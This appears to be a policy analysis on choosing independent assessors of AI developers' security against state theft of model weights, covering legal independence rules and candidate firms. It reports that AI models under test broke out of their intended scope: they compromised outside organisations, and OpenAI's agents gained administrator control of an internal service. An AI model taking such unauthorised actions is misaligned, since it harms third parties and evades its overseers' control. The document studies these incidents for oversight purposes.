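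Two weeks later, METR had seen far more evidence but could publish less of it. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reported that Anthropic had removed from the report most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

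A report on defences against state hackers would probably be cut more heavily, and with better reason, because an exact description of a weakness would help a thief. An insurer or government that has to check the reasoning would need the private version. The public version could at least describe what is missing, as METR does.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. According to the update, an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic presented the arrangement partly as a response to the White House accord, which requires it to hire an external auditor by 31 December.

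The same announcement named Accenture as another evaluator. Accenture has a business installing Claude, but it may well meet Anthropic's definition, which doesn't rule out all large commercial ties. A client should ask which Accenture team is doing the work and whether that work covers the security of the model weights.

An evaluator with this much access also becomes a target. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, and had probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data through a connection left open by accident. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR sensibly investigated with the help of outside security consultants, which also shows that investigating intruders is not its speciality.

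### Irregular and its three customers

The tests that went wrong at Anthropic led to similar admissions by two competitors. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had compromised outside organisations during testing with Irregular. Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) relayed a statement in which a Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and called the firm "an independent testing company".

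The three companies did not have three independent checks, because they shared a tester, Irregular, even if it is independent of each customer in the sense that none owns it. Suppose a tester has a 10% chance of leaving a particular gap in its setup. The chance that all three developers had the gap would be one in a thousand if they hired unrelated testers, but close to one in ten if they hired the same tester and it ran the same exercise for each. Similarly, if one firm gave three developers good ratings for security against state attackers but overlooked the same method of attack each time, all three ratings would be wrong.

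Sharing a supplier has advantages too. A firm with several competing customers depends less on each one and has less reason to favour any of them. Lessons from one developer can also spread quickly, and OpenAI and Meta acknowledged their incidents within about a week of Anthropic's post. But such a firm has a reason to protect all of its customers, and to avoid saying anything about one that would worry the rest.

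Irregular's later conduct fits that concern. According to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, a spokesperson declined to say whether the problem had affected other customers. Irregular later explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had waited for its customers to make their statements first, out of respect for their processes. It said such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations but did not give a total. Confidentiality clauses may explain much of this, but the people whose systems the models attacked were not parties to those contracts.

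The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complaining that outside readers could not check any of Irregular's claims. The article contrasts the postmortem with the response of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had its own incident while testing Claude Mythos 5. The institute named the models, gave the number of incidents and the times it detected them, and promised an independent review. It had no paying customers to consider, which may explain the difference, but one comparison can't prove that public bodies are more candid.

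Irregular also helped Anthropic with the July review, although Irregular's own mistake was one of the main subjects. Anthropic needed that help to understand Irregular's systems. It accepted that both companies should have checked the connections and watched the tests more closely. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it has since asked outside testers who use its models with reduced safeguards to verify before each test that the machines are isolated, and to monitor the tests as they run.

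### What the incidents leave unknown about state hackers

Anthropic's incidents provide almost no evidence about whether a state could steal Claude. The tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive systems, and the models left through a connection that was already open. Anthropic argued that its internal security had played no part, which seems right. It also said it had made a large effort since April to strengthen that security, including cutting the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights and temporarily moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These measures are directly relevant to espionage, but METR's investigation of the incidents did not verify them.

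OpenAI's incident is more informative because the agents broke into some of its research infrastructure. OpenAI reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff traced the activity to a test but advised that it could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. They shut it down, and the tests resumed two days later. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect the related suspicious activity until 19 July.

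An assessor would want to know why the first alert did not lead to a stronger response, since an intrusion by a state might also begin with a warning that looks harmless. The delay is some evidence of weak security, and it fits the reported rating of OpenAI at or just below SL3. It is hard to say how strong this evidence is, because staff expected strange behaviour from models that were practising hacking and might have taken the same signs more seriously elsewhere. OpenAI may also watch the systems that store its most valuable weights more closely than its test machines.

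The agents also differed from state hackers in where they started and what they were trying to do. They began inside OpenAI, on machines it had given them, and were trying to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues found that they only rarely seemed to be trying to avoid detection by people. A foreign intelligence service would have to gain access first, perhaps by bribing an employee, and might then stay hidden for years. Catching the agents within minutes would therefore not have shown that OpenAI could catch a spy.

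CrowdStrike has the experience to judge how a state would have used the same weaknesses, but OpenAI has not announced asking it to do so. METR and Redwood were not given that task and do not specialize in state intrusions. Anthropic has made a similar choice about whom to admit. It is giving people who study Claude's behaviour employee-like access, but it reportedly says that the RAND reviewers who rated its security had no access to its internal systems.

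## Arranging a credible assessment when the qualified firms have ties

Anyone who hires a firm to judge whether a state could steal a developer's model weights will probably have to accept some tie between the firm and the developer. No rule now in force would clearly stop Google's Mandiant from assessing Anthropic, which Google partly owns and hosts, or OpenAI, which Google competes with. The client therefore has to guard against conflicts of interest through its choice of firm and the terms of the contract.

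### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has the most careful definition of independence now in use. Developers of general-purpose AI can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its glossary, an independent outsider must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" (the developer) or on its subsidiaries or associates, and must be free from the developer's control when reaching its conclusions.

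Mandiant would fail this test for Google, its owner. It might pass for Anthropic, because Anthropic depends on Google's chips and money more than Google depends on Anthropic. But the definition doesn't settle whether an owner's dependence counts, so a lawyer could argue that Mandiant fails there too because Google Cloud has come to rely on Anthropic's spending. A competitor's subsidiary would pass more easily, since the definition covers dependence on the developer but not an interest in its failure.

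The code also rarely requires an outside security review. The copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires one only "if internal expertise is inadequate", so the developer judges its own staff. Google could point to Mandiant and conclude that it needs no outside review. The code also sets a low minimum for the attackers developers must plan for. They must plan for insiders and for about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million, but for states only if they expect states to attack.

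California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and to describe how they secure unreleased model weights. The full text, available as *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA's archive of AI laws, includes no test of whether a third party is independent. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, an earlier version would have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

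New York also dropped its audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described a yearly audit by an independent third party, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final law omits it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that developers must instead summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", so a developer could presumably comply by reporting that no outsider took part. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new state office make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office might still require more than a summary.

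The White House accord commits its six signatories to hire an "external auditor". The deadlines Stan lists do not define "external". The word ordinarily excludes a developer's own staff and probably its subsidiaries, but not its investors, cloud providers or competitors.

Illinois has a stricter law that has not yet taken effect. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and large developers must have a yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A version of the bill from before final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, forbids a developer from hiring an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)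 confirms that the signed law includes screening for conflicts of interest.

Even the Illinois wording leaves Mandiant's position uncertain, because Google, not Mandiant, holds the shares in Anthropic. The bill defines "affiliate" to include companies under common control, and it includes affiliates' revenue in its test for which developers are large. But its ban on financial interests doesn't mention affiliates. A court might well treat Google's shares as Mandiant's interest, though a literal reader could disagree.

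| Rule | Would it bar a firm owned by a cloud partner? | Would it bar a firm owned by a competitor? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, voluntary | Probably not, unless the owner's dependence counts | No |
| California SB 53 | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No |
| White House accord, voluntary | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Illinois act, audits from January 2028 | Perhaps, if the owner holds shares in the developer | Not for competition alone |

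The Illinois audit also serves a different purpose from an assessment for an insurer. The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law, including the duty to follow its own published plan for protecting weights. A developer could fulfill that duty even if its plan is weak. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which may be less than a thorough assessment would cost.

A client also cannot rely on legally required incident reports to reveal that an assessor was wrong. Under the California and Illinois laws, a theft of model weights must be reported only if it leads to death, injury or some catastrophic harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied Claude's weights and no such harm followed, neither law would require anyone to report it.

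### Seven arrangements in order of cost

A client can combine the arrangements below, and the expensive ones work badly without the cheap ones. They are ordered only roughly by cost, which can vary. For example, having a firm stand aside costs more if the firm is hard to replace.

| Arrangement | What it cures | What it leaves | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written disclosure of ties | The client's ignorance of them | All the incentives | A filing shows a tie that the firm left out |
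| Standing aside from named developers | The worst pairings | A smaller choice of firms | The excluded firm turns up as a subcontractor |
| Separating staff and data from the owner | Most leaks of files | The owner's power over budgets and careers | The owner's employees appear in access records |
| Two firms with opposed interests | Ratings that lean one way | Blind spots the firms share | Ratings change after the firms confer, with no reason given |
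| A small independent lead with hired specialists | An owner's influence over the conclusions | The specialists' own ties | The lead can't explain a specialist's finding |
| Selection and payment by a third party | The need to please the developer | The developer's control of access | The developer rejects several firms, or the fee is too low for the work |
| A government team | Commercial ties | Political pressure | The report is late, or never appears |

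#### Disclosure and standing aside

A useful disclosure gives names, dates and amounts for shares held by the firm, its owner and any venture fund, and for money paid in either direction. It should also cover deals still under negotiation, which would have mattered in CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI this summer. Everyone who will write the report should list their own shares. The Illinois bill is a good model because it requires the audit report to name the people involved and any conflicts they have.

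Disclosure on its own can make advice worse. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked advisers to help other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and paid some advisers more if the guess was high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave higher figures than those who kept it secret, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A client who receives a long list of ties should therefore change something about the assessment in response.

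The simplest change is for a firm to recuse itself from assessing developers with which it has large ties, as the Google engineer on the Cyber Safety Review Board did when the Board reviewed Microsoft. The recusal should cover the whole firm, including its data and software. If Mandiant declined to assess Anthropic but another firm hired six Mandiant consultants for the job, little would change. Clients can prevent this by requiring their approval for each subcontractor.

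#### Separation from the owner

If a firm with a conflicted owner has skills the client can't find elsewhere, the contract can limit what reaches the owner. The developer keeps all the evidence on its own computers, and a named team reads it there. The owner gives up any right to see the draft. For perhaps two years after the assessment, nobody on the team may work on the owner's AI models or computing clusters.

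Searches of threat data are a less obvious source of leaks. Suppose a Mandiant consultant at OpenAI finds an unfamiliar server address in a log and looks it up in Google's database. Google learns from the search that OpenAI has seen that address. To avoid this, Mandiant could bring a copy of the database into OpenAI's network and search it there. But the copy would soon be out of date, and Google might refuse to release the most sensitive parts, which are the main reason to hire Mandiant.

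Strict separation can also weaken the assessment. The Illinois bill lets developers restrict note-taking and the copying of documents, which is reasonable for a list of security weaknesses. But a consultant who can't keep notes will struggle to connect a strange login in week two with a missing file in week seven.

Access records would reveal a careless breach, but not pressure on the consultants or a secret passed on from memory. Separation therefore protects the developer's secrets better than it protects the report's readers.

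#### Two firms with opposed interests

A client can also hire two firms with opposing ties, one that would prefer a mild finding and one that would prefer a harsh one. Both firms review the same evidence and give the client their ratings before talking to each other. The final report includes any disagreement that remains.

Agreement between such firms is valuable, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer's defences have a 50% chance of being sound, and the two firms' mistakes are unrelated. The friendly firm approves 90% of sound defences and 40% of unsound ones. The competitor approves 60% of sound defences and 10% of unsound ones. If only the friendly firm reports, its approval raises the chance that the defences are sound to 69%. If both approve, the chance rises to 93%. If the friendly firm approves and the competitor doesn't, the chance is still 50%, so the client has to look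 at the evidence rather than the ratings.

The firms may still make the same mistakes. Google and Microsoft compete, but both want customers to believe that large clouds are safe, so investigators from both might overlook the same weakness in how clouds separate their customers. The firms might also trade concessions, with one dropping a criticism of laptops and the other a criticism of data centres. The ratings they gave before conferring would help to expose such a trade.

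This arrangement costs nearly twice as much as hiring a single firm if both firms do all the work, and the developer has to let in a competitor's employees. It costs less if the second firm repeats only a sample of the tests, which the client chooses.

#### An independent lead with hired specialists

A small firm such as Volexity can write the conclusions and bring in outside experts for the skills it lacks. It might hire a chip engineer, a physical-security team and a former intelligence officer. People with ties to the developer can still contribute facts. For example, an Azure engineer can explain how Azure isolates its customers from one another, while the small firm decides whether that would stop a state attacker.

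This works only if the lead understands the answers. A firm that knows little about training clusters may copy the Microsoft engineer's explanation into its report, in which case Microsoft would have written its own assessment. The client can check the lead's understanding by asking it to explain the most important finding, and what would have changed that finding, without any specialists in the room.

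Because a small firm may depend heavily on one contract, the client should pay in advance, and the developer should promise not to hire the firm for other work for a year or two.

#### Selection and payment by a third party

The Gujarat experiment suggests that it matters a great deal who chooses, pays and checks an auditor. An insurer, a group of large customers or a jointly funded body could do all three for an assessment of an AI developer. It would keep a list of qualified firms, remove those with large ties to the developer, and pick one of the rest at random. The developer could object to a firm in writing, and the report would include the objection.

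Even the Illinois law, the strictest of the current rules, leaves the developer to hire and pay its own auditor. Developers might slowly gain control of a fund they financed, especially if its managers hoped to work for them later. An insurer could also have ties, as the insurance companies in CrowdStrike's coalition do.

The EU code lets a developer go without an outside evaluation of a model's dangers if a proper search for an evaluator fails, for example a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A fund could run the same kind of call for security assessors and publish who applied, which would show whether independent firms are as scarce as they seem.

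### Whether a government team would be more independent

A government team owns no shares in Anthropic and sells no cloud services, and it may know about foreign intelligence operations that no private firm has seen. In 2023 a team from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, simulated an attack by state hackers on a large federal agency, which didn't notice for about five months. CISA published the results the next year without naming the agency, which few private clients would have allowed. But CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025 and may no longer have enough people for such work.

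The US government's AI testing centre would not be an obvious substitute, because testing whether a model can find software flaws is very different from testing whether a spy could steal the model. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, studies what AI models can do and how safe they are. In May 2026, before the centre took its present name, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government evaluate their new models before release, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

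CAISSI is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Five assessments at $2 million each would use up the budget. The centre has no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

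The same story, citing two former officials who asked not to be named, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that the connection could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs.

An earlier report supports the story and gives a more ordinary reason for the change. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a 12 October article in The Information about a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials, who would report to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited Kratsios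 and Cairncross six months earlier to help run the centre, so the White House may not have become involved against the secretary's wishes.

Nobody has shown that the White House changed a CAISSI finding, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because the centre has stopped publishing its reports. Congress began asking why in August. The government has also kept its rulebook for testing models private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan's argument that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". There is more reason to keep a report on defences against spies secret, but doing so also makes political interference easier to hide.

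An intelligence agency would also have a conflict of interest if it did the assessment. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the US intelligence agencies and is also President Trump's AI czar, responsible for coordinating efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. A finding that China could steal the best American models might help him argue for more security spending, but it might also embarrass companies whose success he has to promote. The agency could therefore face pressure to overstate or understate the threat, and that pressure could change after an election or a quarrel between the president and a developer.

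Government agencies are probably most useful as a source of intelligence. They could brief a private firm's cleared staff on how state groups have attacked similar targets, and the firm could then do the tests and write the conclusions. If a government team leads the assessment, it could give a congressional committee a sealed copy of its first complete draft. Anyone who later softened the report would know that a copy of the draft existed outside the White House.

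### Choosing an assessor for Anthropic

Suppose an insurer wants to know whether Anthropic meets SL3 and how far it is from SL4. The insurer begins with the best-known investigators and the four firms that could lead the assessment without a large tie. The table also shows how each firm's role would change for OpenAI and Google. "Evidence only" means the insurer would accept a firm's records and any demonstration others can repeat, but not its ratings.

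| Firm | For Anthropic | For OpenAI | For Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Evidence only, about Google's cloud | Evidence only; its owner competes | Evidence only; Google owns it |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Evidence only, about their clouds | Evidence only, about their clouds | No; both compete with Google |
| CrowdStrike | Evidence only, about its Falcon software | No; it advised OpenAI this summer | Second firm |
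| Unit 42 | Second firm, except on Google's cloud | Second firm, except on Google's cloud | No; its owner relies on Google's cloud |
| Talos | No; its owner bought shares | Reserve | Second firm |
| NCC Group | Lead | Possible lead | Reserve; it has reviewed Google's hardware |
| BAE Systems | Reserve | Reserve; its owner works with Microsoft | Lead |
| Sophos | Reserve | Reserve | Reserve |
| Volexity | Possible lead | Lead | Possible lead |

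NCC Group is the best fit for Anthropic because its staff can both attempt the theft and recognise a state intruder. Before signing, the insurer would have to check NCC's current ownership and the US export rules on foreign staff. The contract should let the insurer leave without penalty if a company with a stake in an AI developer buys NCC.

Next, NCC needs a complete list of the places that hold Claude's weights. The EU code calls for "a secure internal registry" of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, so a developer that follows the code should already have one. NCC can compare the registry with network records and cloud bills to look for forgotten copies. If the registry includes machines at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, the insurer should ask all three for access before the work starts.

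Some cloud providers may well refuse to be examined. NCC should mark those clouds "not examined", and the insurer should set its premium as if a state might break into them. If Claude relies on the sealed Google hardware that NCC has already reviewed, another specialist should check that hardware.

Anthropic is listed on the stock market, so an unpublished finding that a state could steal Claude might move its share price. Everyone who sees the draft should therefore agree not to trade shares in Anthropic, Google or Amazon until the finding is public or out of date. The insurer should choose NCC and pay it directly. Anthropic may correct factual errors and ask for dangerous details to stay private, but it should not see the ratings until NCC has given them to the insurer.

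The insurer would use an independent lead and hired specialists, paid by an outside party. That would cost more than hiring CrowdStrike alone, but it would avoid CrowdStrike's ties to Anthropic.

### Repeating the choice for OpenAI and Google

NCC could also lead the OpenAI assessment, but the two developers would then share one assessor's blind spots, as Irregular's customers did. Volexity is a better choice if it can find enough people. Microsoft's Azure cloud service is likely to be an important part of any review of OpenAI, and Volexity has published unwelcome facts about Microsoft products before. In March 2021 it exposed a Chinese group that was using previously unknown flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software.

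Volexity would need a second firm to attempt the theft. Unit 42 could do this outside Google's cloud if OpenAI doesn't rely on Palo Alto Networks' firewalls to protect the weights. The target should be a dummy file as large as the real model, stored beside it under the same protections. OpenAI could check a successful theft itself, so Palo Alto Networks' close relationship with Google would hardly matter. If Unit 42 failed, Volexity, which has smaller ties, should judge how much evidence of security the failure provides.

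This arrangement is a milder form of the team with opposed interests. The purest form would pair Microsoft with Mandiant, but OpenAI would probably give Mandiant very little access.

For Google, Unit 42 is no longer a candidate because its owner relies on Google's cloud, while CrowdStrike and Talos become possible second firms. BAE Systems could lead. Its closeness to the British government may be less awkward at Google DeepMind, which is based in London, than at a company in San Francisco, although much of the work would still involve American data centres. Talos could test the networks. Google designs much of its own networking equipment, so Talos would less often have to judge Cisco's products.

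Google trains Gemini on its own chips in its own data centres, so if BAE is refused access to a data centre, that is Google's decision and not a cloud provider's. BAE should also ask for Mandiant's internal reports on Google in their original form. Any difference between these reports and what Google tells outsiders would be informative.

Selection by a third party is especially important for Google, which could reward almost any security firm through its cloud business. Both CrowdStrike and Cisco might hope to sell more through Google Cloud. The insurer should ask each candidate what it sells there, and should pick the second firm without telling Google which other firms it considered.

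### Questions to ask about a finished assessment

Many readers will see a report only after someone else has arranged it. They can still ask the following:

- Who owned the assessor when it signed the contract, and who owned it when it delivered the report? The answer should include the owner's shares in the developer and its competitors, and any deal under negotiation at the time.
- Who chose the assessor, who paid it, and how much? The fee should be enough for the number of people and weeks that the tests would need. The reader should also ask which other firms the developer turned down.
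- Which copies of the weights did the assessor test, and which did it only read about? Each cloud needs its own answer, and a certificate doesn't count as a test.
- What did the developer or its cloud providers stop the assessor from examining? If a limit on time, tools or dates kept the assessor away from the most valuable systems, the rating should not cover them.
- What changed between the first full draft and the final report, and who asked for the change? A developer may have good reason to remove a server's name, but not to turn a critical failure into a moderate one.
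- What did the developer withhold from this version, and has anyone independent read the rest? California and Illinois let developers redact the documents they publish under these laws, but generally require them to describe what they removed and why. Even so, DLA Piper (2026) points out that the Illinois law gives no state body an explicit right to see an unredacted audit report. A reader who can't see the full version should at least find out whether an insurer or a regulator has.
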